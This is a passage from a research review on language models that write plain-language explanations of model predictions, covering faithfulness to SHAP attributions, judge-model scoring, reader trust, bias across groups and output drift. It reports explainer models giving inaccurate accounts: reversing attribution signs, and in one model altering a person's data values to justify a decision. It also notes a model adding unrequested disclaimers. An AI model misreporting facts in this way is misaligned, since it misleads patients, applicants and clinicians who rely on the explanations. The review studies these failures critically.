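Explanations written without SHAP scored 4.49 for accuracy, against 4.53 with it, even though the model could only guess at the reasons for a prediction. Under the rubric, judges were to check only the information supplied in the prompt and not to penalise the omission of anything else. An explanation that wrongly blamed last week's high consumption could therefore get full marks, because the prompt contained no attribution to contradict it. These scores mostly measure plausibility, and a fluent guess can be about as plausible as a faithful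 account.

The forecast also affected the ratings. Explanations of the most accurate forecasting model scored 4.53 for relevance to lay readers, and those of the least accurate machine-learning model scored 4.12. The prompts included each forecasting model's past errors, and the rubric covered whether the explanation helped with "understanding and trusting the prediction". A good forecast is easier to explain in a reassuring way. A hospital that changed its predictive model and its explainer model at the same time could not tell from such a score which change had helped.

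### Eight models in intensive care

The closest clinical counterpart is the critical-care study by Yeh and colleagues, whose predictive model estimates the risk of death in intensive care from the records of a Boston hospital. The language model has a much wider task than explaining the prediction. It receives the patient's measurements, the predicted risk and the SHAP values, and writes a report that interprets the risk factors and recommends examinations, treatment and follow-up.

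Eight models, none from the Claude family, each wrote reports on the same 360 admissions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the reports with IMPACT, a list of 25 items worth up to four points each. The items cover integration, mastery, precision, applicability, comprehensiveness and timeliness.

| Model | IMPACT score (0–100) | Output per report (thousand tokens) | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
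| GPT-5 mini | 96.0 | 9.4 | $2.00 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 93.4 | 4.4 | $0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 90.4 | 3.2 | $10.00 |
| Grok-3 | 88.2 | 2.9 | $15.00 |
| o3-mini | 83.7 | 4.0 | $4.40 |
| GPT-4o mini | 83.5 | 2.2 | $0.60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78.3 | 2.0 | $0.30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.0 | 1.5 | $0.60 |

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B beat GPT-4o, and its output cost about a twelfth as much per report, but both Llama models, also open-weight, came last. A hospital switching from GPT-4o to an open-weight model could therefore have gained 3 points or lost 12, so the label "open-weight" is evidently too broad to predict quality. Yeh and colleagues ran all eight models through Microsoft's cloud, so the comparison does not cover the practical problems of running a model inside a hospital. The models are also at least a year old, and the spread between their scores is more informative than their ranking.

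Output length, measured in tokens (the words and word fragments that a model produces), varied about sixfold. Without o3-mini, the models rank in the same order by score as by length. This may partly reflect a bias towards long text in the judge, but a longer report can also deserve a higher score, because IMPACT has a section on comprehensiveness and gives zero for anything absent. The token counts for the three reasoning models, including o3-mini, may also include intermediate reasoning that clinicians don't see. Yeh and colleagues describe o3-mini's style as short, which would fit its low score despite a high token count. A fair comparison would need the length of the finished reports, or a word limit like the one in the electricity study.

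### How far the judge agreed with clinicians

Yeh and colleagues compared the judge's ratings with people's, which the electricity study did not do. Six intensive-care doctors, residents and nurses, working in panels of three, rated 90 reports with the same list of items. The intraclass correlation between their average ratings and Claude's was 0.979, on a measure that reaches 1 when raters give identical scores.

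This figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-4o wrote all 90 reports using three prompts of very different quality. In the study's next experiment, reports from the same three prompts averaged about 70, 78 and 90 points, while reports from any one prompt differed by only two or three points. With that spread, two raters who agreed on which prompts were better, but not at all on individual reports from the same prompt, would still have a correlation of about 0.92. The test shows that Claude can distinguish poor prompts from good ones much as clinicians do, but not that it would rank GPT-4o and Llama as they would, because the clinicians never rated any reports by Llama. Yeh and colleagues add that judge models may agree because they share training data, and that Claude may give higher scores to text resembling its own.

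The next experiment also tested how much the attributions contributed. GPT-4o wrote reports on 120 admissions, with and without the predicted risk and SHAP values. Adding these raised its score from 68.4 to 69.8 with the simplest prompt, from 72.3 to 77.6 with a detailed prompt, and from 88.6 to 89.8 with a five-turn conversation in place of a single request. All three gains were statistically significant but small compared with the 20-point difference between the simplest prompt and the conversation. GPT-4o could apparently use the measurements to work out most of the content that the judge scored highly.

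IMPACT cannot test faithfulness, because reports written without the attributions, which could be faithful to them only by luck, still scored 88.6 with the best prompt. In an example from Yeh and colleagues, the reports from GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini list the same main risk factors. The GPT-5 mini report also includes possible causes and alternative diagnoses, which come from general medical knowledge rather than the SHAP values. These additions may be useful to a doctor and probably help explain the higher score.

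### What readers prefer

Readers mostly like narrative explanations. In the surveys by Martens and colleagues, lay readers found GPT-4's SHAP narratives convincing in 93% of cases, and data scientists in 78%. Only 39% of the data scientists said that the narratives increased their confidence in their own understanding, although 92% expected them to do so for a general audience. Five data scientists objected that the narratives made assumptions that were not necessarily correct, which one called "postulating beyond the facts".

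Martens and colleagues also tested how well 68 people understood credit decisions. Each person answered four kinds of question, once with a narrative and once with a SHAP chart.

| Question | Correct with narrative | Correct with chart |
|---|---|---|
| Which sentence best sums up the reasons? | 84% | 34% |
| What happens if two features change? | 65% | 49% |
| Which statement matches the explanation? | 68% | 62% |
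| Would you grant the loan? (same decision as the model) | 44% | 44% |

The biggest gain was on the first question, as expected, because GPT-4 had been prompted to end each narrative with a summary. The gain on the second question is more impressive, since readers had to apply the explanation to a new situation. Neither format brought people's decisions closer to the model's, though that isn't necessarily a failure, because the model can be wrong.

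Survey respondents judged whether a narrative was convincing, not whether it was correct. One narrative printed in the paper describes a loan applicant as living in "their own house", although the data table directly above it lists the applicant as renting. The sentence sounds plausible, so a reader would have to check it against the table to catch the error, and narratives are attractive largely because they spare readers that work.

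In a pilot study with 20 people, Zytek and colleagues asked how well narratives and charts helped participants know when to trust the algorithm. Participants rated narratives 3.86 out of 5 and charts 3.09. Later experiments tested whether narratives actually have this effect.

### Whether readers decide better

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, recruited 320 people online. Each judged 20 cases, predicting either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's predictions. One group saw only these, and the others also read explanations in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. GPT-4o explained its own predictions without any attributions, so the experiment provides no evidence about faithfulness. But the predictions were the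 same for every style, much as a risk score stays the same when a hospital replaces only the explainer model.

The explanations made no detectable difference to how often people were right. People followed GPT-4o's prediction more often when they read a neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone. An exploratory analysis suggests that much of this increase came from cases in which GPT-4o was wrong, which may explain why accuracy did not improve. More persuasive wording did not increase reliance further. Fewer people beat GPT-4o's accuracy with a persuasive explanation (about 23%) than with a neutral one or none (about 31%), but this difference could be due to chance.

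The team behind the electricity study ran a follow-up to test whether its highly rated explanations were useful. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote explanations of 60 weekly forecasts and also simulated lay readers. The simulated readers estimated the size of the forecast's error, predicted how the forecast would change with different inputs, and tried to apply what they had learned to new forecasts. Adding an explanation to the SHAP values did not significantly improve their accuracy on any task. The main conclusions held when the researchers accounted for which model had written the explanation, although DeepSeek-R1 had clearly outscored GPT-4o in the earlier ratings.

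One experiment replaced each explanation with one written for a different week. Readers identified the size of the error in 45.0% of cases without an explanation, 47.9% with the right one and 45.8% with the wrong one, differences small enough to be due to chance. Their average confidence, on a scale of 1 to 5, was 3.81, 3.95 and 3.90 respectively. The researchers conclude that text raises confidence whatever it contains. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because the rise with the wrong explanation fell just short of statistical significance. The accuracy figures are clearer and give no sign that the right explanation helped readers more than the wrong one.

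The last experiment is the most relevant to a hospital. The researchers replaced the household's past consumption with values absurd for the season, very low in winter and very high in summer, then recalculated the forecasts and SHAP values and had new explanations written. These explanations were meant to be faithful to SHAP values that no longer made sense. Readers recognised 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without an explanation, but only 15% with one. On normal weeks, they correctly called the forecast reliable slightly more often with an explanation (98% against 95%), so the explanations seem to have made them more trusting in both cases.

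A clinical equivalent would be a creatinine level entered as 21 instead of 2.1. A faithful narrative would attribute the very high risk mainly to poor kidney function. That explanation sounds sensible, so it could make the typing error harder to notice.

Part of the effect may come from the prompt, which instructed the explainer models to help the reader understand "how much confidence can be placed in" the forecast. In the printed example for a normal week, GPT-4o described the forecast of 175 kilowatt-hours as reasonably trustworthy, with a margin of 25, but the household used 208. It also wrote that the season raised the forecast "slightly", although season had by far the largest attribution, at 24 kilowatt-hours. The stand-in readers were language models, and people may react differently. The researchers expect people to be more easily swayed by fluent text but have not tested this.

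## How a change of model changes what the patient or clinician is told

Before a hospital replaces its explainer model, it needs to know which statements in its narratives will change, which ratings don't show. The best evidence comes from Van den Bulck and colleagues, who gave five explainer models the same 400 cases and compared every narrative with its attributions. The cases come from lending, employment and education, so the results show how language models handle attributions in general, but not how often the models would make errors on clinical data.

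### Five models and 400 unwelcome decisions

The four datasets cover loan applications from 1970s Germany, employees of private companies in Saudi Arabia, pupils at two Portuguese schools, and American law students. For each, Van den Bulck and colleagues trained a random forest, a predictive model that averages many decision trees, and attached an unwelcome decision to every bad prediction. For example, a loan applicant rated a high credit risk is refused, and a pupil who seems likely to fail has to take extra classes. They drew 100 of these decisions from each dataset.

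On 29 and 30 October 2026, the researchers sent the same prompts at temperature zero to five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o mini from OpenAI, and two open-weight models from Mistral AI, Mistral Large and the much smaller Ministral 14B. The prompts had the layout described earlier, with comparison values from people who had received the better decision. The researchers checked 100 extractions by hand and also verified those behind every significant difference they found between social groups.

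The first five columns of figures show sign accuracy, and all figures are percentages.

| Model | Credit | Employment | School | Law | All four | Rank accuracy | Value accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.0 | 99.3 | 97.7 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 92.4 | 98.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.7 | 98.0 | 91.7 | 95.3 | 94.4 | 90.6 | 99.8 |
| Mistral Large | 81.0 | 92.3 | 88.0 | 97.3 | 89.7 | 80.5 | 95.0 |
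| Ministral 14B | 67.8 | 71.7 | 72.1 | 92.8 | 76.2 | 72.8 | 92.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.5 | 64.0 | 71.0 | 89.2 | 71.2 | 72.5 | 95.5 |

All five models copied numbers well. They also stated the predicted probability correctly in every narrative, except on the employment data, where Ministral was correct 90.5% of the time. The two small models mostly made mistakes in interpreting the numbers. A reader who checked a GPT-4o mini narrative against the person's file would find about 95% of the values correct, and might reasonably trust the rest of the narrative.

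The more expensive models were generally more accurate. Claude's output cost $7.50 per million tokens, Mistral Large's $0.75 and Ministral's $0.10. A hospital that wants an open-weight model could get better accuracy from Mistral Large than from Ministral, but would need much more powerful hardware to run it itself.

The size of the gap also depends on the data. Replacing Claude with GPT-4o mini would lower sign accuracy by about 10 points on the law data and 37 on the credit data. Even the two best models differ in how accurately they order the reasons. On the credit data, rank accuracy was 84% for Claude and 93% for GPT-4.1, but on the employment data it was 96% for Claude and 81% for GPT-4.1. In 82% of rank errors, the model gave the right three features in the wrong order.

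### From single directions to whole narratives

Each narrative covers three attributions, and getting the direction of any one wrong makes the narrative wrong. If errors were independent, the chance of getting all three directions right would be the sign accuracy cubed, which is 0.986³ = 0.96 for Claude and 0.712³ = 0.36 for GPT-4o mini.

Even without assuming that errors are random, the error rate $e$ limits the share of fully correct narratives. The share is lowest, at $1-3e$, if no narrative contains more than one error, and highest, at $1-e$, if every narrative with an error contains three.

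| Model | Lowest possible | If errors were random | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 96% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 84% | 94% |
| Mistral Large | 69% | 72% | 90% |
| Ministral 14B | 29% | 44% | 76% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14% | 36% | 71% |

For the weaker models, the true share is probably higher than the middle column shows, because errors cluster in some people's narratives. Most errors concern *favourable* features, those whose attributions pushed towards the better outcome. The two small models presented 51% to 59% of favourable features as reasons for the bad decision, while Claude did so with 3%. At a rate of 55%, a narrative about three favourable features would get every direction right about 9% of the time (0.45³), while one about three unfavourable features would usually be correct.

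The same error rates set limits on how many stated directions would change if one model replaced another. Suppose a hospital moves from Claude to Ministral to keep patient data on its own machines, and the error rates stay the same. At least 22% of the stated directions would change (23.8 − 1.4), even if Ministral repeated every one of Claude's mistakes. If the two models never made the same mistake, 25% would change. The range is much wider for a switch between Ministral and GPT-4o mini, which have similar error rates: between 5% and 53% would change. Van den Bulck and colleagues have published all their narratives and extractions, so anyone can count the actual changes.

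### When an attribution is surprising

Van den Bulck and colleagues call the most common kind of error a *plausible falsehood*, a statement that sounds reasonable but contradicts the attributions. In 86% of sign errors, the narrative presented a favourable feature as a reason for the bad decision. The researchers read the narratives and identified two ways this happens.

In some narratives, what the explainer model learned in training overrides the attribution. In the clearest example, from the employment data, a random forest predicting whether employees would leave treated one to five years of work experience as favourable in every case. GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 narratives on the grounds that greater experience "correlates with stability and commitment", a view many personnel managers would share.

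Three values in the credit data sound bad but counted in the applicant's favour: no checking account, no known savings, and a credit history labelled "critical". Mistakes about them make up 43% of the sign errors on that dataset. GPT-4o mini never described them correctly, while Claude and GPT-4.1 did so 80% to 94% of the time. In one narrative, Claude wrote that a critical history "actually worked in your favor" and added that over 40% of approved borrowers had the same label. The prompts for all five models, including GPT-4o mini, contained these comparison figures.

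In an earlier experiment by Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, language models corrected implausible directions in attributions that the researchers had reversed. Here the models did the same with real attributions.

Clinical models can also produce surprising attributions. Suppose a hospital watches patients with heart failure so closely that fewer of them deteriorate. A predictive model trained on its records may then give heart failure a negative attribution. An explainer model that follows general medical knowledge would misreport this by writing that heart failure raised the risk. The doctor would find that plausible and so would not learn that the predictive model treats heart failure as protective, a fault the doctor should know about before relying on the model.

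### When nothing seems to support the decision

In other narratives, the explainer model misstates the facts in a way that supports the decision. This happened most often with the school data, where all three of the largest attributions pushed towards passing in 33% of cases. These pupils still had to take extra classes because the researchers had set the threshold at a 10% risk of failure to get enough cases. The correct explanation would be that the main factors all lowered the risk, but not below the threshold.

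Ministral and Mistral Large often described favourable features as problems. Some pupils who had never failed a class were told "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past". This matters for hospitals because a warning system for a rare and dangerous event also needs a low threshold, so a patient with a 12% risk of deterioration may trigger an alarm even though most of their measurements are reassuring.

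GPT-4o mini sometimes changed the data as well. On the employment data, it replaced some employees' values with the most common value among employees who received the better decision, then wrote an explanation to match. Employees who had received job offers from other companies read that they "have had limited external offers", which might suggest a lack of confidence in their current role. This is worse than a wrong direction. The employee knows that the statement is false, but a patient usually can't tell when an explanation misstates a laboratory result.

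*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) describes a similar failure in a credit-scoring tool. The explainer model was Microsoft's phi-2, with only 2.7 billion parameters. The paper examines one applicant in detail, a 34-year-old tenant with an income of $92,000 who wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The predictive model put the probability of default at 94%, mainly because of the size of the loan.

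| Feature | Attribution | Narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the loan | +0.330 | not mentioned |
| Renting a home | +0.118 | raises risk |
| Venture as purpose | −0.072 | raises risk |
| Income | −0.057 | raises risk |
| Age | −0.009 | raises risk |

The narrative gave a direction for four features and reversed three of them. It also left out that the applicant wanted to borrow a full year's income, the fact that best explains the prediction. The four attributions in the prompt did not include age, so phi-2 had no stated direction to copy for it.

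Pratama and Tseng suggest two causes. The first is that the direction of some attributions varies between applicants. Income raised the risk for about half of the applicants they analysed and lowered it for the rest. That doesn't explain much, because an explainer model only has to report the sign for the applicant being explained. The second is that associations phi-2 had learned about credit overrode the attributions. This fits the venture loan, which sounds risky, but not the income, since a high income would be expected to lower the risk. If phi-2 was generating text to justify a "high risk" rating, that would explain all three reversals.

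This is a single case from a very small and old model, and Pratama and Tseng stress that it is not an estimate of how often such failures occur. Their attributions also average SHAP and LIME values, which did not agree well on the order of importance. Still, the case shows that a common set of precautions can fail. The prompt contained only a few drivers and a short profile, and it instructed phi-2 to translate and not to infer. Phi-2 was also set to always choose the most likely next word, which makes its output repeatable, so another run would have produced the same errors.

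### Two drugs that the patient was not receiving

*NEURON* explains predictions of death in hospital for patients with acute heart failure. Its 18 inputs include four drugs, each recorded as 1 if the patient received it and 0 if not, and the prompt explained this code. In some runs, a small open-weight model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, still wrote that the patient was receiving dobutamine and dopamine when the patient was receiving neither.

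Doctors give these drugs to support a failing heart or raise very low blood pressure, so the error makes the patient seem much sicker. In the records used in *NEURON*, 9.9% of the patients who died had received dobutamine, compared with 3.9% of those who survived. A clinician at the bedside would probably notice the mistake, but someone reading the narrative elsewhere, such as a consultant on the telephone or a relative, might not.

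The *NEURON* team chose a larger model, Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters, for its final system and found it more reliable. Over 30 runs with the same patient data and attributions, its narratives mentioned nearly the same clinical factors every time. The team did not run the same test on Gemma or report how often Gemma's error occurred, so this is not a matched comparison. The stability score would also not detect the drug error, because it counts both "receiving dobutamine" and "not receiving dobutamine" as mentions of dobutamine. The larger model still added information that the prompt did not support.

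Even so, the example shows how an ordinary practical decision could change what a clinician reads. The Gemma model takes up 4 GB and the Qwen model 9 GB. A hospital could use the smaller one only because its computer had too little memory for the larger one, and the rest of the software would run as before.

### Extra features, disclaimers and tone

Narratives can differ a good deal even when they report the main attributions correctly. Van den Bulck and colleagues' prompt listed every feature in the person's profile but gave attributions for only three, so a narrative could include or omit the others. GPT-4.1 rarely mentioned them. On the employment data, which has 23 of these secondary features, it mentioned 0.2% of them, or about one feature per 20 narratives. Mistral Large mentioned 11.8%, or nearly three per narrative.

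A hospital that replaced GPT-4.1 with Mistral Large would therefore find several new facts in each explanation. The facts may be right, but the prompt contains no attributions for them, so any claim that they affected the prediction is a guess. Sign accuracy doesn't cover these facts either. For example, Claude's narrative about the applicant with the critical credit history suggests borrowing less because the requested sum is nearly double the average. This may be good advice, but loan size was not among the three attributions Claude received.

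The choice of secondary features was biased towards favourable ones. On the law data, 45% of narratives mentioned an undergraduate grade average above the average for accepted applicants, but only 25% mentioned one below it. The explainer models seem to have included good grades as consolation. Clinical narratives with the same bias would mention a patient's healthy weight more often than an unhealthy one, which could make them too reassuring.

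Claude also added a disclaimer to a quarter of its narratives about law school applicants, telling the applicants that their gender and race had played no part in the decision. The other four models rarely did. The disclaimers were true, because the predictive model had used neither characteristic. But the prompt limited narratives to 250 words, and Claude's narratives with a disclaimer mentioned 10.7% of the secondary features, compared with 23.6% for those without one.

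Tone also varied, with Claude averaging 0.41 and Ministral 0.29 on the word-count score described earlier. The difference was larger on the credit data, where Claude averaged 0.32 and GPT-4o mini 0.04. Those two scores mean that, out of every 100 words counted as positive or negative, Claude used 66 positive words and GPT-4o mini used 52. The score handles ordinary terms such as "risk" poorly, but this matters less here because all the models were describing the same data.

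So two refused applicants with identical files could get different letters, one encouraging and the other discouraging, depending on which model the bank used. Van den Bulck and colleagues did not test how people react to these differences.

### Who receives the worse explanation

An explainer model can apply the same rule to everyone and still serve some groups worse. GPT-4o mini's mistake about work experience affected only employees with one to five years of experience, a group that included 53% of the women and 26% of the men. As a result, the model got the direction of the most important feature right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. The gap between younger and older employees was about the same.

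To find the cause, the researchers changed one characteristic in the prompt at a time. When they relabelled young employees as older, accuracy hardly changed (34% before and 32% after). The language model was therefore responding to the employees' experience, not their age, so removing age and sex from the prompt would not have solved the problem.

Very low creatinine can be a sign of muscle loss, so a predictive model might assign a higher risk to patients who have it. An explainer model that associates low creatinine with healthy kidneys could wrongly describe it as lowering the predicted risk. Frail, elderly patients would be most affected.

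Van den Bulck and colleagues found 19 significant differences in accuracy between groups or between versions of the prompt. None involved Claude or GPT-4.1, which made too few mistakes for such differences to appear. They also found 34 differences in which features a narrative mentioned, and half of these involved Claude, even though it was the most faithful model overall.

Many of Claude's differences came from the disclaimers. Claude added one for 12% of white law school applicants, 38% of non-white applicants and 60% of Hispanic applicants. When the researchers relabelled non-white applicants as white, the rate fell from 38% to 10%, so race itself triggered the disclaimers. They took up space that could have gone to the applicant's own record. Non-white applicants' narratives mentioned 14.7% of the secondary features when the prompt included race and 28.0% when it didn't. The law data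 have only three secondary features, so including race lowered the average from about 0.8 features to 0.4.

The example most relevant to medicine concerns pupils' health, which the school data include. The predictive model did not use this information, as the prompt stated, but GPT-4o mini still mentioned health in 28% of narratives about pupils in poor health and in 2% of the others. Nearly half of these mentions included the claim that health affected the outcome. When the researchers relabelled pupils in good health as having bad health, the share of narratives that mentioned health rose from 2% to 44%.

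Differences in tone were smaller. GPT-4.1 wrote slightly less positively about boys (0.37) than about girls (0.44), and relabelling girls as boys lowered their score to 0.36. Here too, a model with good accuracy scores changed its output based on a characteristic that was not used in the prediction.

Withholding such characteristics from the explainer model removed most of the differences in disclaimers and tone, but it made GPT-4o mini less accurate. That model gave a false account of the job offers in 6 of 38 cases when the prompt included age, sex and health, and in 20 when it didn't. The job offers themselves were unchanged, so the behaviour of a weak model can depend on lines in the prompt that seem irrelevant.

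Only the two most expensive models, with the characteristics withheld, showed no significant differences between social groups. The researchers warn that their sample was too small to rule out minor differences. A hospital often could not withhold all of these characteristics, because age and sex are ordinary inputs to clinical predictions. For the invented ward patient, age has the second-largest attribution, and an explainer model cannot report that attribution without knowing the patient's age. Race, or any other characteristic that the predictive model does not use, would be easier to leave out.

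### Newer models and how often they guess

Most of these models are no longer their makers' best. phi-2 dates from 2023, GPT-4o mini from 2024, and GPT-4.1, Gemma 3 and both Mistral models from 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is more recent, but *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5* (Riley, 2026) reported newer models from both Anthropic and OpenAI five weeks before Van den Bulck and colleagues ran their experiment. By mid-November, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first for general ability and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

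Older models remain relevant because clinics can keep using them. In October 2026, Van den Bulck and colleagues could still call a July 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o mini. They expect accuracy to improve as models do, which seems likely given the gap between the large and small models they tested. But a newer version may not score higher. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues measured a sign accuracy of at least 96% for a 2024 version of Mistral Large, while the December 2025 version scored 89.7% in Van den Bulck and colleagues' study. That study used different data and prompts, and all its cases involved an unwelcome decision, so the newer version is not necessarily worse.

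None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra as explainer models. There is indirect evidence from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge that the firm revised in October 2026. It measures how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer:

$$\text{guessing rate}=\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers}+\text{partial answers}+\text{refusals to answer}}$$

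The differences are very large. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4%. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67 (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones). It must therefore have answered about 12% wrongly, which is more than half of the questions it didn't answer correctly. So a model can answer most questions correctly and still often give wrong answers to the rest instead of leaving them unanswered.

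The rate can also differ sharply between models from the same provider. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at the highest effort setting.

These figures do not predict sign accuracy, because the test measures recall of facts, whereas an explainer model only has to report the attributions in its prompt. A model that often guesses may still copy every direction correctly. The guessing rate is more relevant to what the prompt does not state, such as why the ward patient's creatinine is high. A model that often guesses might add a cause that one that guesses less would leave out, such as the dehydration in the earlier example.

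## Why the same model can give a different explanation later

A hospital can keep the same explainer model for years and still find that the model's narratives change. Suppose the hospital's software sends the ward patient's prompt to a hosted model in January and the same prompt again in July, and nobody at the hospital has changed anything in between. The January narrative contains only the four attributions, but the July narrative also includes a claim that the patient's kidneys are probably failing.

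Random sampling and rounding can make two answers differ even when the hospital sends the same prompt twice, a minute apart. The provider can also send a request to a different model, release a new snapshot under the same name, change hidden instructions or filters, or retire a version. *Drift* is a change over time in how an explainer model answers the same input.

### Changes that come from the patient or the prediction

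An explanation can change without any drift in the explainer model. If the patient's creatinine rises, the attributions change and the narrative should change with them. Retraining the predictive model can change the attributions even if the patient's measurements stay the same. New reference data can too, because SHAP measures attributions relative to the model's average prediction over those data.

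All of these changes alter the numbers in the prompt, so a hospital that stores its prompts can compare the old one with the new one. If they match character for character, the different explanation comes from the explainer model or the systems around it.

Aronson, Machini and colleagues (2024), in *Preparing to Integrate Generative Pretrained Transformer Series 4 models into Genetic Variant Assessment*, similarly distinguish four places where drift can start in a tool based on GPT-4: the input data, the hospital's own program, the provider's systems and the language model. The hospital controls only its own program. It will probably hear about a new model version without knowing how much has changed, and it may not hear about some of the provider's other updates.

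### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same text

Above temperature zero, the software draws words at random. A *seed* is the starting number for the random number generator, so reusing a seed should repeat the draws. Temperature zero removes the draws, so the same prompt should produce the same text every time, but often it doesn't.

The reason is that most language models run in 16-bit number formats, which keep only a few significant digits, so rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a common 16-bit format. The next number above 1 that BF16 can represent is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives a sum that rounds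 down to 1, and the same happens when 0.0027 is added.

A language model does billions of such calculations for every word, and a different graphics processor (GPU) can do them in a different order. The resulting errors are tiny, but they can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one machine setup. On another, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Each later word depends on the earlier ones, so the two texts can diverge from that point on.

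Hardware changes are rare, but the order of the additions can also change throughout the day on a busy server. The server processes requests from several customers together in a *batch*, and the size of the batch can affect the order. Willison (2025) quotes researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, who consider varying server load the main reason that hosted models give inconsistent answers. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be repeatable for any one batch, but the customer cannot control which batch a request joins. The ward patient's narrative can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at the time.

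Yuan and colleagues measured the combined effect by running four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Across the 12 setups, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on maths problems had a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points, and the length of its answers typically varied by 124 tokens. A small reasoning model's accuracy on a harder test had a standard deviation of 9 points. With 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps more digits, Llama's figures fell to 0.1 points and 3 tokens, and the reasoning model's variation on the harder test disappeared. A five-sentence narrative has fewer chances to diverge than a long maths solution, unless the explainer model reasons at length before it writes.

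Rounding probably affects some parts of a narrative more than others. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that rounding hardly changes probabilities close to 0 or 1 but has a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. A good explainer model should give "2.1 mg/dL" a probability close to 1, because it copies the value from the prompt. The probability of adding a possible cause may be much further from 0 or 1, so these additions are more likely to appear in some runs but not others. A weaker model might give "raises" and "lowers" similar probabilities for a surprising attribution, so even the stated direction could change between runs.

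Rounding differences are avoidable. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes serving software that produces identical text whatever else is in the batch, although such methods are generally slower. A hospital that runs its own model can decide whether the delay is acceptable, but the provider decides if the model is hosted.

### What the provider can change

Providers can also answer a request with a different model from the one the customer named. Watter, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating metadata annotation in collaborative research centers*, warn that providers may silently use a compressed copy or a substitute when their servers are busy. Outsiders have little means of checking. *compar:IA* (2026) describes the French government's public website for comparing language models and reports that the site's operators can't verify whether an answer from a closed model comes from the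 model alone, since the provider may have added routing or other processing before or after it.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for substitution that needs only the returned text from the provider. It scores how improbable each answer is under the model that the provider claims to be using, and counts the answers that are too improbable. In simulations in which a cheaper model answered 10% of 200 requests, the test usually detected it. But when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, run by its own developer with its usual settings, the detection rate never exceeded 7%, even when the substitute answered a quarter of 400 requests. The test also requires a copy of the claimed model's parameters, so a hospital could not use it on a closed model such as Claude or GPT.

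A *system prompt* is a set of instructions that a provider or developer places before the user's prompt. One of the hosts in Mei and colleagues' study adds its own system prompt. Their test flagged this host in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones, even though they had no reason to think it was using the wrong model. Hidden instructions can therefore alter the text as noticeably as a change of model. A provider may also run filters that block or edit some answers, and if it makes them stricter, a clinician could get a refusal instead of an explanation.

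Even a hospital that keeps everything it can constant has to change models when the provider retires the one it uses. Watter and colleagues used a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro that was available in November 2025. By the time their paper appeared in September 2026, Google had retired that model name and nobody could call that version any longer.

The table shows which causes a hospital can remove by fixing the snapshot, the temperature or the seed.

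| Cause | Dated snapshot | Temperature zero | Fixed seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | no | yes, if the host applies it | largely |
| Rounding, batches and hardware | no | no | no |
| Routing to another model | only if the provider honours the request | no | no |
| New snapshot behind an old name | yes | no | no |
| Changed system prompt or filter | not reliably | no | no |
| Retirement | no, only delays it | no | no |

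A seed removes most of the variation from random sampling, but not all, because rounding can change the probabilities and the same random number may then select a different word. Setting the temperature to zero has no effect if the host ignores it, and in the survey of 105 models described earlier, this happened with nearly half of them. Mei and colleagues tested 36 hosted copies for this, and six seemed to ignore the setting.

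### What stays fixed with a downloaded model

Downloading an open-weight model protects a hospital from routing, silent updates and retirement, because the parameters stay on its own disk. The model's explanations can still change if the hospital changes how it runs the model.

Compression is the most common change. *Quantization* compresses a model by storing each parameter in fewer bits, so it needs less memory. The 9 GB Qwen model in *NEURON*, for example, uses about 5 bits per parameter and would need 28 GB at the usual 16 bits. A technician who installed a differently compressed file would still see the same model name.

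The effect of compression on quality is hard to judge from published scores. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026) reports that many published accuracy losses are smaller than the random error of the tests behind them. A small accuracy loss also does not mean the text stays the same. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared the wording of many answers instead of their accuracy. With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, their test had a median detection rate of 77% for altered models, most of them compressed. A hospital could therefore compress its explainer model, see no loss of accuracy and still get noticeably different narratives.

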